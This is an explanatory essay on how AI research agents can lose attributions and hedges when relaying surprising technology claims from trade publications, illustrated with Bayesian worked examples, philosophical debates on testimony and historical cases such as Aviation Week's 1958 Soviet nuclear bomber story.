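# How AI research assistants should weigh surprising technology claims in trade publications

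## Why a surprising technology claim in a trade outlet is hard to weigh

AI research assistants are language models that search the web and write answers or reports from what they find. The more elaborate ones, called research agents, plan and run many searches on their own before writing. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to the field, lists OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit among the products. Some of what these assistants find comes from trade sources, which are publications for a single industry or profession, such as an aviation weekly or a battery news site. Trade sources occasionally report as fact a fringe technical claim, meaning a claim that some technology exists or works when specialists consider this very unlikely or nobody has made evidence for it public. The assistant then has to decide how much one article should change its conclusion.

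Suppose the manager of a chain of remote telephone masts asks a research agent whether any new power source could replace the diesel generators. The best search result is an article in a respected magazine for power engineers, headlined "Fuel-free unit keeps mast on air for six months". The opening paragraph describes a sealed box the size of a suitcase that has run a mast since spring without fuel, sunlight or a grid connection. In the fourth paragraph, the reporter attributes this claim to the chief executive of the start-up that makes the box. In the ninth, the reporter adds that the company has released no measurements and expects an outside laboratory to test the unit next year. The article may accurately report what the reporter heard, but neither that nor the magazine's reputation establishes whether the box works.

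### From question to report

Research agents have different components, but *AI for Auto-Research* reports that they increasingly share one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. The claim about the box can lose its source or its hedges at any of these stages.

*Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which an orchestrator (a model that directs other models) first splits the user's question into tasks. Each task holds a search query and a short description of what the reader agents should look for. With a task worded "find power sources that run masts without fuel", the reader agents look for products but have no instruction to check who measured the power output.

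The agent then searches. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a minimal set of tools in which a search returns only a title, an address and a snippet for each result, and a separate command fetches the page. Until the agent fetches the magazine article, it has only the headline and perhaps a line of the opening paragraph, neither of which mentions the chief executive. If it stops there, it has the claim and the address of a respectable outlet, but no source or evidence for the claim.

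If the agent does open the page, a reader agent copies out whatever fits its task, including the first paragraph. The ninth paragraph covers the missing measurements but doesn't mention a power source, so the reader agent can leave it out without writing anything false.

Next, an aggregator merges and condenses the extracts into what *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* calls a mini-report. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) tested how well models keep limits and qualifications when they summarise, comparing 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Even when the prompt asked for accuracy, most of the models stated results more broadly than the originals did; DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries were nearly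 five times as likely as human ones to contain broad generalisations. Those models are now old and the texts were scientific papers, so the rates may not hold for a current model reading a trade magazine. But the newer models in that test tended to do worse than the older ones, so it would be rash to assume that the problem has gone away by itself. In the mast case, this error would turn "one unit, on one mast, by the maker's account" into "runs masts without fuel".

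A report can cite its source correctly and still omit who made the claim. The multi-agent system just described tags each piece of evidence with an identifier made from the page's address, so the final report keeps the link to the magazine. But the tag does not record that the reporter was quoting a chief executive.

By the time the agent writes, it may be working mostly from notes. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) prints the instructions for one such agent, which reviews a stored memory of its findings and answers once it is confident that it has everything it needs. If a hedge was never saved to that memory, the agent cannot include it in the answer. In a workflow from *DeepSynth-Eval* (2026), a survey-writing benchmark, the model builds its outline from summaries and then reads in full only the sources it judged critical.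 The outline could therefore give the fuel-free unit its own section before the model has read paragraph nine. If the article is among the sources picked, the model can still correct the wording after reading it in full.

The usual standards for a finished report would not catch the error either. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* calls for reports that rest on the collected evidence, reconcile their sources and cover the task. The claim "A fuel-free unit has powered a telephone mast for six months" rests on the collected evidence because the page contains that sentence. The sources also agree if two other sites have reprinted the start-up's announcement.

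### Strengths and weaknesses of the trade press

An assistant that ignored trade sources to avoid these problems would lose useful information. Corrigan (2018), in *Making Implicit Methods Explicit*, assessed the trade press as evidence for scholars who study media companies, and judged it timely and reasonably accurate on most matters. Executives tell trade journals things that they would not tell the general public, and Corrigan quotes a description of such journals as "industries facing inward and talking to themselves". Trade journals also cover developments early. One comparison that Corrigan cites found that the communication trades gave more attention than newspapers to the period when the Clinton administration's plan for a national information infrastructure was still taking shape. If a new kind of generator did come to market, a magazine for power engineers would be a sensible place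 to look for the first report of it.

Corrigan's reservations concern subjects in which the industry has a stake, such as new technology. When the video recorder was new, advertising magazines forecast its spread accurately and at length, but oversold what it would do for advertisers. In a later dispute over digital copy protection, entertainment publications favoured strong copyright, while information-technology publications defended exceptions for fair use. In both cases the publications leaned towards what their readers' industry hoped for. A magazine for power engineers likewise has some reason to be hopeful about a new power source, though no obvious reason to misreport who now heads a utility.

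Trade magazines also face pressure from advertisers. Many are sent free to people who make purchasing decisions, and the publisher sells advertisers from the same industry access to those readers. In a 1990 survey that Corrigan cites, two-thirds of farm-magazine journalists said advertisers had threatened to withdraw advertisements over editorial coverage, and half said advertisers had done so. The survey is old and covers one sector, but the business model is still common. In a library guide for students, George Mason University recommends trade journals for their insider accounts but warns that readers can find it difficult to tell advertising from content in them.

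Trade reporters also seldom test the technology they cover. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Trade Sources*, a textbook chapter, notes that trade articles carry practical news of an occupation and do not report the writers' own experiments or studies. When a trade reporter writes that a device works, the information nearly always came from someone else. Often the source is the company, since trade reporters rely on industry contacts and press releases for ideas, background and quotations. Press releases are plentiful. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) drew on up to 537,413 of them from just three distribution services between January 2022 and September 2024, or roughly 16,000 a month.

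The best measurements of how press releases shape the news come from health reporting, where researchers can compare each release with a peer-reviewed paper. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) compared 534 releases from leading journals with the papers and 582 news stories. When a paper reported only a correlation and the release presented it as cause and effect, 80 per cent of the news stories overstated it too, compared with 26 per cent when the release kept to the paper. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the analysis with releases from British universities and found 82 and 16 per cent. The first study also found a link for exaggerated health advice, but the second did not, perhaps because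 exaggeration in advice is hard to define.

Caveats also pass from press releases into news stories. Sumner and colleagues found that when a release included a caveat about a causal claim, the odds of a caveat in the resulting news were about nine and a half times higher. They found no sign that caveats discouraged journalists, but only 14 per cent of the relevant releases had one. News stories can repeat factual errors from releases too. In *Disseminating Research News in HCI* (2020), a computing researcher recalls a university release that wrongly named the US Department of Defense as a project's funder, and the error appeared in international news for days.

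These findings are all correlational, and none concerns batteries or reactors. Start-ups often announce technology without a paper, so their wording may be less constrained. Still, the health studies suggest that if a trade article lacks hedges, there is a fair chance they were dropped before the reporter saw anything, so its confident tone is poor evidence that anyone checked the claim.

Wikipedia's volunteer editors face this problem constantly and have written rules for it. The Signpost (2018), the encyclopedia's community newspaper, reported that a series of discussions about promotional editing led in March 2018 to a major revision of the guideline on which organisations merit an article. Under that guideline, editors presume that coverage in trade magazines does not establish a company's importance, because companies use these magazines to become more visible. A feature in a leading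 magazine can still count if it is clearly independent. The guideline does not address whether a given claim is true.

*Churnalism*, an essay by the contributor Northamerica1000, has no official standing but is more helpful for judging a single claim. To spot press releases that pass for journalism, it suggests looking for a staff writer's byline, searching for the headline elsewhere, and comparing the text with other coverage. If several business outlets carry an implausible story in nearly identical words, as happened with a company's announcement that its telescope had detected invisible entities, editors should treat none of them as reliable on that subject. The essay also warns that a quotation from a chief executive does not prove that the reporter copied a release, since nearly every story about a company quotes the company, including the *Wall Street Journal*'s exposé of the blood-testing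 firm Theranos.

However, an assistant will often find no other outlet's article to compare. In the data behind *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), 28,735 of the 32,789 press releases that received coverage were covered by only one outlet. For most stories of this kind, an assistant would do better to look for the press release itself.

### Four things an outlet may be doing

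Much of the difficulty comes from sentences that look alike and commit the outlet to very different things. The mast article could contain any of these:

| What the outlet is doing | Example | What is true if the outlet is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting that someone said it | "The unit has run for six months, according to the company's chief executive." | The chief executive made the claim. |
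| Reporting that someone tested it | "Engineers at a university laboratory ran the unit for six months and logged its output." | A test took place, with a tester and a log. |
| Asserting it | "The unit runs without fuel." | The unit works. |
| Repeating another outlet | "The unit runs without fuel, an industry newsletter reported last week." | The newsletter published the claim. |

A claim stated as fact, with no attribution, implies the most certainty but gives readers the least to check. The reporter may have tested the technology, or an editor may have cut "according to the company's chief executive" to save space, and a reader cannot tell which. A research agent removes the same kind of attribution whenever it condenses a quotation into a finding.

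A reported test is stronger evidence than a start-up's word alone because it points to a primary record the assistant can look for, such as the test report, paper, filing or dataset behind the story. The assistant should also check who ran the test, since results from the start-up's own staff still rely on the start-up's word. A test planned for next year doesn't count as evidence yet because it has no results.

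Repetition is easy to mistake for confirmation. *Move Over, New York Times*, from the press release distributor Business Wire, urges businesses to court trade reporters partly because mainstream reporters look for stories in small outlets. A national newspaper's item on the fuel-free unit might therefore trace back to the magazine, and through it to the same chief executive. Companies have also begun to write directly for AI systems. The public relations firm 5WPR advises brands to publish their own data and research so that they become primary sources for AI engines as the trade press shrinks. Both firms have services to sell, and their advice doesn't prove that the method works. But a document on a company's website can have the tables and method section of a primary record and still have the same author as the announcement.

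### Two ways to be wrong

An assistant can fail the mast manager in two ways. One is credulity, which means accepting claims more often or more firmly than the evidence warrants. If the assistant writes that fuel-free units are now in service, the manager may pay a deposit, let the diesel contract lapse and discover in winter that the masts have no power. The report may also go to colleagues, who see a citation to a respected magazine and have no reason to doubt it.

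Reflexive dismissal is rejecting a claim because it sounds strange, without weighing the evidence offered. Suppose the box is really a compact new kind of battery that its maker has described badly. If an agent calls the story impossible, the manager goes on paying diesel bills for years. The agent also discards the useful part of the article, which is that the company expects an outside laboratory to test the unit next year. This error tends to stay hidden because nobody complains about missing a product they never heard of. Language models are particularly vulnerable to it because their learned knowledge stops at some date, and a real invention from after that date can seem as implausible as a false one.

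Both errors depend partly on the prior, which is the probability an assistant assigns to a claim before reading the report. The prior might be quite high for a slightly better battery, but it should be very low for a sealed box that powers a mast for half a year with no known energy source. How far one article should raise it depends on how readily such articles appear about devices that do not work.

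An assistant is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about four in five of the claims it calls "80 per cent likely" should turn out to be true. Discernment is the ability to tell true claims from false ones, which is different from a general tendency to accept or reject claims. Suppose ten of twenty surprising claims are true. A trusting assistant accepts nine of the true claims and eight of the false ones, while a suspicious assistant accepts two of the true claims and one of the false ones. The suspicious assistant accepts far fewer false claims, but it is no better at telling true from false, because each assistant accepts just one more true claim than false. An assistant that accepts eight true claims and two false ones has discernment. An assistant that answers "50 per cent" to all twenty is perfectly calibrated over the set, but its answers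 don't help a reader tell which claims are true.

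## How much a report should change belief

How far one article should move an assistant is partly a matter of arithmetic. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the report would appear if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would appear if the claim were false. If a magazine is equally likely to print the story in either case, the ratio is 1 and the story should not change belief in the claim, however well written it is.

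### One article about the fuel-free unit

Suppose the mast manager's assistant starts with a prior probability of 0.5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 199, that the fuel-free unit works. (All the figures here are invented.) The power magazine is careful, and prints such a story with probability 0.6 if the unit works and 0.01 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 60, so the odds become 60 to 199, and the posterior (the probability after the report) is about 23 per cent.

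Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100,000 claims like this one, 500 are true and 99,500 are false. The magazine prints 300 of the true claims and 995 of the false ones, so 300 of its 1,295 stories are true. Most are false even though the magazine rejects 99% of false claims, because false claims far outnumber true ones. Still, the article raises the probability from one in 200 to nearly one in four, which is ample reason to look for the test report.

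But an assistant seldom knows how careful an outlet is. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the magazine merely relays announcements about new technology, printing them with probability 0.6 if they are true and 0.3 if they are false. The probability of the story if the unit does not work is then 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.097, and 0.09 of that comes from the possibility of relaying. This lowers the likelihood ratio from 60 to about 6.2, and the posterior from 23 per cent to about 3 per cent.

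### Revising trust in the outlet

The same article is also evidence about what kind of magazine this is. A careful magazine would have only about a 0.013 probability of running this story, since the claim is probably false and such a magazine rarely prints false claims. A relayer would have a probability of about 0.30, making it some 23 times more likely to run the story. The chance that this magazine is a relayer therefore rises from 30 per cent to about 91 per cent.

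This change in belief comes mostly from the strangeness of the claim. If the magazine had reported something the assistant already thought 80 per cent likely, the chance that the magazine relays claims unchecked would have risen only from 30 to 32 per cent. A strange story has two main explanations, a surprising truth or a lax outlet, and the less likely the truth is, the more likely a lax outlet becomes.

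An assistant should apply its lower trust to the magazine's next strange story, which would then raise a 0.5 per cent prior to only about 1.1 per cent. It should not use the lower trust to judge the first story again. The 3 per cent already allows for the chance of relaying, so a second judgement would count the story's strangeness twice and reduce the figure to 1.1 per cent.

The loss of trust should apply only to the magazine's stories about new technology, and it should not be permanent. If an outside laboratory later shows that the unit works, the chance that the magazine is a relayer returns to 30 per cent, because in this example careful magazines and relayers print true stories equally often.

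### More outlets and easy tests

Suppose a second magazine carries the story. If that magazine is known to be careful and did its own investigation of the unit, its report also has a likelihood ratio of 60, and the two reports together raise the prior to about 95 per cent. If it only rewrote the start-up's announcement, it would have done so whether or not the unit works, so its ratio is 1 and the posterior stays at 23 per cent. If it checked the announcement lightly before rewriting it, and would run the story with probability 0.5 if true and 0.45 if false, its report would lift the 23 per cent to about 25.

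In *Hume's Abject Failure*, a book on testimony for miracles, the philosopher Earman shows that if each witness reports an event with probability p when it happened and q when it did not, and none influences another, the likelihood ratio for N witnesses is (p/q)^N. Even poor witnesses can therefore provide strong evidence together. If each would say that a unit works with probability 0.9 when it does and 0.6 when it does not, fourteen such reports would raise a prior of 0.5 per cent to above 50 per cent.

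That result holds only if the reports are independent. Earman gives the example of people who say that aliens abducted them. Many of them draw similar captors and tell similar stories, and Earman takes this as a sign that they have seen the same television programmes. Likewise, fourteen articles that quote the same chief executive should count as roughly one report.

Assistants should weigh tests with similar care. Suppose the start-up invites reporters to watch the box run a mast for an afternoon. If the mast draws one kilowatt, it uses five kilowatt-hours in five hours, which an ordinary suitcase-sized battery can supply. The demonstration would succeed with probability 0.95 if the unit works as described and perhaps 0.9 if the box hides a battery. The ratio of these probabilities is barely above 1, so a successful demonstration raises a belief of 3 per cent only to 3.2 per cent.

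Running at one kilowatt for six months takes about 4,400 kilowatt-hours, while a suitcase full of lithium-ion cells holds a few tens of kilowatt-hours. If a laboratory sealed the box, watched it throughout and metered the output, a hidden battery would run out before the test ended. Suppose a working unit would pass with probability 0.9 and a useless one with probability 0.01, which allows for fraud and faulty meters. A pass would then raise the probability that the device works from 3 per cent to about 74 per cent. For any reported test, an assistant should check whether a mundane explanation could also account for the result.

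### Hume, Price and the lottery

Eighteenth-century philosophers argued over the same problem in reports of miracles. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, Hume held that we trust witnesses only because experience has shown that they usually tell the truth. We also learn from experience how nature behaves, and in all our experience the dead have stayed dead. When someone reports a resurrection, Hume therefore asks whether it is more likely that the witness is lying or mistaken, or that the event happened. His rule is to "always reject the greater miracle", meaning the less likely of the two.

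Richard Price, the minister who had prepared Bayes's essay for publication, thought Hume's rule would reject too many true reports. Price imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and reports nine uncommon events, such as a birth of triplets or a death by lightning. Each event is rarer than an error by the newspaper, so Hume's rule seems to reject all nine reports, even though about six of them should be true. In a more extreme case, the odds against any particular order of 50,000 lottery tickets are enormous before the draw, yet people rightly accept an ordinary report of the result.

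Laplace's calculations, which Earman reprints alongside Price's text, show how a lottery report differs from a miracle report. An urn holds a thousand numbered tickets, and a witness who is wrong one time in ten announces that number 79 was drawn. The prior is one in a thousand and the posterior is 90 per cent, as Price would expect. If the urn instead holds 999 black balls and one white, the same witness might announce that the white ball was drawn. The prior and the witness's reliability are unchanged, but the posterior is 9 in 1,008, or just under 1 per cent.

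The two cases differ in how many false answers the witness could give. A witness who misreports the ticket could name any of 999 numbers, so false reports of "79" are very rare, whereas a witness who misreports a black ball can only call it white, so false reports of "white" are common. If the witness has money on 79, false reports of that number become more common too. Laplace supposes that such a witness, when lying, would name 79 one time in nine, which lowers the probability that 79 was drawn from 90 per cent to 7.5.

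Price saw part of this. He observed that we readily believe a report that number 1,500 came first out of the lottery but hesitate over number 1, though the two are equally likely, because number 1 makes a better story and so gives someone a reason to invent it. Price wrongly thought that only the suspicion of deceit could have this effect. In Earman's version of the urn, an honest witness misperceives the colour one time in ten, and the posterior is still about 1 in 112.

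Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, corrects Hume's rule by comparing how likely the event is with how likely a false report of that same event is, instead of using the witness's general rate of error. Hume's original version works for a yes-or-no medical test, which can be wrong in only one way, but fails for a lottery. The corrected version is less sweeping, because the reader has to ask how often people make this particular mistake.

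The fuel-free unit is much more like the white ball than like ticket 79. If the generator does not work, the obvious false claim to make is that it does, and the start-up has a stake in making it. With a prior of 0.5 per cent, a magazine's report alone would make the claim more likely than not only if the magazine printed such stories about useless devices less than 0.3 per cent of the time.

Some details in a report are specific enough that independent agreement on them is good evidence. If two laboratories that had no contact both found that output fell by 3.7 per cent in the fourth month, shared error would be a poor explanation, because mistaken laboratories would probably have found different figures. The same figure in two magazines adds little evidence, since one may have copied it from the other.

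A publication's track record is most useful when it covers the same kind of story as the one in question. The two-in-three record of Price's newspaper was for uncommon facts, so it applied to the story being judged. A battery weekly may be right 99 times in 100 about appointments and factory openings, but that is little evidence that its stories on new sources of energy are accurate.

### Models of a source of unknown reliability

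The worked example had just two kinds of magazine. Philosophers have built more general models in which a reader revises belief in the claim and trust in the source together. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, treat a source as either perfectly reliable or random. A random source confirms the claim with some fixed probability a, whatever the truth. If h is the prior for the claim and r the initial trust, then after one positive report:

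probability that the claim is true = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a)

probability that the source is reliable = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

Trust therefore rises when h is greater than a and falls when h is smaller. If a is 0.5 and trust starts at 70 per cent, a report of something 80 per cent likely raises trust to about 79 per cent. A report of the fuel-free unit cuts trust from 70 per cent to about 2 per cent, and leaves the probability of the claim itself at just under 3 per cent.

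In the philosopher Erik Olsson's model, the reader spreads belief over every degree of reliability, from a source that is always right to one that is always wrong, instead of assuming that a source is either perfect or random. The reader then multiplies the odds on a claim by M/(1 − M), where M is the average of that spread. Suppose M starts at two-thirds. A report of the fuel-free unit doubles the odds, which raises the probability from 0.5 per cent to about 1 per cent. It also lowers M to almost exactly one half, so the source's next report would add almost nothing. If M falls below one half, the reader treats the source's reports as evidence that their claims are false.

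That last feature makes sense for a habitual liar but not for trade magazines. Even a relayer is at least as likely to print a true announcement as a false one, so its story should never lower an assistant's belief that the unit works. An assistant that lowered its belief because of the story would be dismissing the claim reflexively, even if it used an equation to do so.

Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, tested both models in simulation. Each simulated reader received ten reports from one source and revised its belief in the claim after each report. The sources ranged from always wrong to always right. With even odds on the claim and initial trust of about two-thirds, readers who also revised their trust in the source ended up hardly more accurate than readers who kept it fixed. None of them identified a consistent liar, although Olsson's model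 allows for one. A reader who starts out mildly trusting a liar comes to believe the lie, and then takes each repetition as further evidence that the source is reliable.

Telling the readers how often such claims are true improved their estimates of trust, at least in Olsson's model, but improved their accuracy much less. When the claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, the readers relied so heavily on that knowledge that they almost ignored the reports.

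Merdes and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that both models rate a source by whether its claims fit what the reader already believes. Checking how the source's earlier claims turned out would be sounder, and some source-scoring software attempts this, but many sources have no such record. A reader who revises trust after every report can also reach different conclusions from the same reports in a different order, which is a risk for a research agent that reads one page at a time. Recalculating from all the reports together removes the effect of order, but the initial guess about reliability then keeps influencing the result no matter how many reports come in.

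Both models also assume that the source vouches for the claim itself. Often a source reports evidence instead, as a laboratory does when it sends a doctor the result of a blood test. The evidence may then be misleading, or the source may misreport it. Suppose the assistant knows of the six-month test, which had a ratio of 90, only from an article. If the article would report a pass with probability 0.9 when the unit had passed and 0.05 when it had not, the ratio falls to about 14. Finding the laboratory's own report would bring it most of the way back to 90.

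In Bovens and Hartmann's model, where an unreliable source answers at random, two positive readings from one instrument can confirm a result better than one from each of two instruments. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001) challenges the general assumption that two instruments confirm better. Say an instrument has a 10 per cent chance of being reliable, and otherwise gives a positive reading at random one time in ten. Two positive readings from it have a likelihood ratio of about 12, while one positive reading from each of two such instruments has a ratio of only about 4.5. A random instrument would seldom read positive twice running, so the repetition suggests that the instrument works.

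In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau objects to the assumption that unreliable sources give random reports. This objection clearly applies to technology claims. A badly calibrated power meter gives the same wrong reading every day, and a start-up that overstates its results in March will probably overstate them in June. It is safer for a research assistant to follow the ordinary advice and look for a different laboratory with a different meter.

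### What people do

People revise their trust in roughly the way these models describe. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, gave participants short scenarios. In one example, a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict recommended either drinking plenty of fluids or taking valium for a severe cough. In one experiment, 131 people rated the source's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after learning its claim. Expected claims raised the ratings by about 0.45 points, and unexpected ones lowered them by about 1.1.

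When the team repeated this with 79 people recruited online, the rise appeared again. The drop after unexpected claims was only 0.2 points, too uncertain to show whether there was any effect. In another experiment, with no mention of reliability, 416 people read an expected or an unexpected claim and then judged an unrelated one from the same source. They found the later claim about 0.6 points more convincing if the earlier one had been expected.

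In two further experiments, claims became less convincing when an unreliable source made them, which fits Olsson's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's. (Olsson co-wrote the paper.) Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, who studied sources that share a background, found support for Bovens and Hartmann's model instead, so the choice between the models remains open.

Collins and colleagues point out a danger in trusting a source less because its claims are unexpected. Their participants did this without proof that the claims were false. When two groups disagree, each can dismiss the other's sources merely for disagreeing, which moves their views further apart. An assistant that starts out wrong about a technology could dismiss good sources in the same way.

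### Where the numbers come from

All of this depends on guessed inputs. The prior should come from how often claims of the same kind have proved true, but the assistant must choose the kind. The same device might count as a new generator, a sealed box that needs no fuel, or a start-up product without published measurements, and each kind would give a different rate. Earman raises the same difficulty about witnesses to miracles. Religious enthusiasts in general may often deceive themselves, while a group determined to keep false miracles off the record may seldom do so.

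Physics helps narrow the choice of prior, as the battery arithmetic did, but it doesn't justify choosing zero, because no evidence could shift a prior of zero. Earman declines to set the probability of alien visits at zero for this reason, and would change position if someone produced pieces of a flying saucer.

Error rates are no easier to estimate. The table shows the posterior for the fuel-free unit under different guesses at these rates, with the prior still at 0.5 per cent.

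| Chance that the magazine is a relayer | Careful magazine prints 0.1% of false claims | Prints 1% | Prints 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 23% | 6% |
| 10% | 9% | 7% | 4% |
| 30% | 3.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% |

If the magazine is certain to have checked the claim, the probability that the claim is true depends greatly on how careful the magazine is. If there is a 30 per cent chance that it relayed the claim without checking, its carefulness hardly matters, since most false stories would come from relaying anyway. An assistant therefore gains more from finding out whether the reporter checked this particular claim than from refining its estimate of the magazine's general accuracy. Modest changes in the guesses move the probability from 2 per cent to 75, so it would be misleading to give the manager "3 per cent" as though someone had measured it.

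Searching introduces another error, because a research agent looks through many outlets and picks whichever one has a relevant story. The figure of 0.01 is the chance that one particular careful magazine prints a false story. If the claim were false and a hundred careful magazines judged it independently, the chance that at least one would print it would be about 63 per cent. "I found an article" would then have a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.6, not 60. If the other ninety-nine magazines had heard of the unit, their silence would be strong evidence against it.

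A prior can also go out of date. Hume wrote of an Indian prince who refused to believe in frost, and thought the prince reasoned justly. Price discussed a similar story about a king of Siam and blamed the king's disbelief on ignorance. Experience of a warm country is little evidence of how water behaves in a cold one. Similarly, a language model's training data are little evidence about an invention that appears after the data end.

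Suppose comparable units have come into use since the assistant's training, and an up-to-date prior would be 20 per cent. After reading the article from the magazine that may be a relayer, the assistant should then give the claim a probability of about 61 per cent, but with the old prior it gives 3 per cent. The old prior also leads it to put the chance that the magazine is a relayer at 91 per cent, when the figure should be about 55. The assistant then also discounts the magazine's next report, which might have corrected the mistake.

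One remedy is to build the doubt into the prior. If the assistant allows a 5 per cent chance that its knowledge is out of date in this way, the prior rises from 0.5 to about 1.5 per cent, and the same article then raises it to about 8.5 per cent. A better remedy is to search for what has changed in the field since training, and to set the prior before weighing the article.

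## What became of striking technology claims in the press

The fuel-free unit is made up, but the press has printed many real claims like it, and the outcome of some is now fairly clear. For each claim, it helps to ask what the outlet printed, what the story was based on, what a careful reader could have checked that day, and what became of the claim.

### The Soviet nuclear bomber of 1958

On 1 December 1958 the American trade magazine Aviation Week reported that the Soviet Union had won the race to nuclear-powered flight. It ran the headline "Soviets Flight Testing Nuclear Bomber" and printed engineering sketches of the aircraft. N.Z. Press Association's *Atom-Powered Bomber* relayed the details to New Zealand newspaper readers the next day. The magazine described a bomber about 195 feet long, with a wingspan of 78 feet. It said that a nuclear engine under each wing gave 70,000 pounds of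 thrust and that an ordinary turbojet at each wingtip helped with take-off. It also said that the aircraft had been flying near Moscow for at least two months and that many foreigners had seen it. Its editor, Robert Hotz, wrote an editorial blaming American politicians for underfunding their own nuclear aircraft programme.

The story was based on a real aeroplane, the Myasishchev M-50, which Western officials called Bounder. It was 188 feet 7 inches long with a span of 82 feet 4 inches, so the magazine's figures were within about 5 per cent. As in the article, it had two engines under the wings and two at the wingtips. But all four were conventional turbojets, and the aircraft had not yet flown. A history of the M-50 by Old Machine Press (2014) records that engineers took it apart in October 1958 to move it to a test centre, where taxi tests showed that it needed changes. It first flew on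 27 October 1959, almost eleven months after the article appeared.

How the reactors got into the story is less certain. Garthoff (2016), who worked for the CIA at the time, found that the article contained secrets that also appeared in a classified intelligence estimate three weeks later, so somebody had leaked them. But the analysts wrote in that estimate only that they could not exclude a nuclear-powered design. Ingenium's *Fakes that pay off*, a three-part history from a Canadian museum group, suggests a possible step between the intelligence and the article. General Electric, which was developing a nuclear aircraft engine for the American programme, held a technical briefing for officials in early November 1958. The briefing document included drawings of a Soviet nuclear-powered aircraft named Bounder that closely resemble the magazine's.

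Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. Garthoff concludes that most of the article was invented to win support for the American programme. *1958*, Aviation Week's later retrospective, calls the story an "elaborate hoax" in which the magazine took part unwittingly. The accurate details made the false claim about reactors more persuasive. Anyone who had seen the M-50, or a good photograph of it, could have sketched its shape and placed its engines without knowing what was inside them, so a reader who confirmed the dimensions would have learned nothing about the reactors.

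Ingenium describes several useful checks that were available within a day or so. Western sources in Moscow had not heard of the aircraft or of anyone who had seen it, which fits badly with the claim that a crowd of foreign observers had. The US Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, said he was "highly skeptical". London's *Daily Telegraph* asked why a government that boasted about its missiles would keep quiet about this, and why designers would hang very heavy nuclear engines halfway along the wings when the fuselage was the more sensible place. The real aircraft's engines could sit there because they were ordinary jets. TIME reported that nobody else had confirmed the story, and that American planners thought the reactor and its shielding would make any such aircraft too heavy and slow for modern war.

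The timing was suspicious too. On 2 December the French daily *Le Figaro* observed that President Eisenhower had called meetings about military spending for that same day. The magazine also had a poor record on this kind of story. In February 1954, as Ingenium recounts, it had published blurry photographs of two new Soviet bombers, neither of which existed, a few days before a discussion of the American bomber budget.

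A reader looking for support would also have found plenty. Hundreds of newspapers carried the claim, and the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* backed it almost at once. Some Defense Department officials told United Press International that it appeared to contain some truth. About ten days earlier, Donald Keirn, the general in charge of the American work on nuclear aircraft engines, had told reporters that a Soviet nuclear aircraft might fly before the end of the year. In February 1959 a General Electric engineer assured a meeting of aviation writers that the article was substantially accurate. Keirn and the engineer both worked on the American programme, which stood to gain from the claim. A colleague of the engineer cited a Radio Moscow broadcast as further evidence, but the announcer had promised the first tests of atomic engines for 1959, and the aircraft had supposedly already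 flown in 1958.

Eisenhower told a press conference on 10 December that there was no intelligence to support the story. In November 1959 Vasily Yemelyanov, who ran the Soviet atomic energy authority, told American reporters that his country had flown no such aircraft and would have been proud to announce one. Garthoff, who was interpreting, asked him again in private, and Yemelyanov said there was a military programme because "it would be foolish not to" have one. In 1961 the Soviet Union flew a reactor aboard a modified Tu-95 bomber, but the reactor did not propel the aircraft, and the Soviets then abandoned the effort. A reader who dismissed the whole subject as American propaganda would therefore also have been wrong.

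In November 1961 the Soviet defence minister and the head of military intelligence proposed spreading a legend that Soviet designers had developed a nuclear bomber of unlimited range from the M-50. Garthoff suspects that the fuss over the magazine's false article helped inspire the proposal, but he found no sign that anyone carried it out. If they had, Western analysts might have counted the legend as a second source for the article's claim.

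### A nuclear-powered missile that may well be real

In March 2018 President Putin announced that Russia was developing a cruise missile with a nuclear engine and almost unlimited range, later named Burevestnik. Many Western experts were sceptical, and five years later Associated Press' *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023) still described them as sceptical. In October 2025 Russia announced a flight of about 15 hours and 14,000 kilometres. TWZ's *Skyfall Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Long-Range Test Claimed By Russia* handled this well for a specialist defence site. The headline attributes the claim to Russia, and the article states that nobody yet knew whether the figures were accurate.

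At first the claim rested on statements by Russian officials and a few video clips. Better evidence came from an accident. Hecla and Kemp (2026) recount in *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* that an explosion in August 2019 killed at least five Russian nuclear scientists who were recovering a test missile. Russia's weather service reported short-lived fission products in the air nearby, then deleted the statement. A government has little reason to invent an embarrassing leak, so this is fairly strong evidence that the missile had a working reactor aboard, though it doesn't establish that the reactor had ever propelled the missile.

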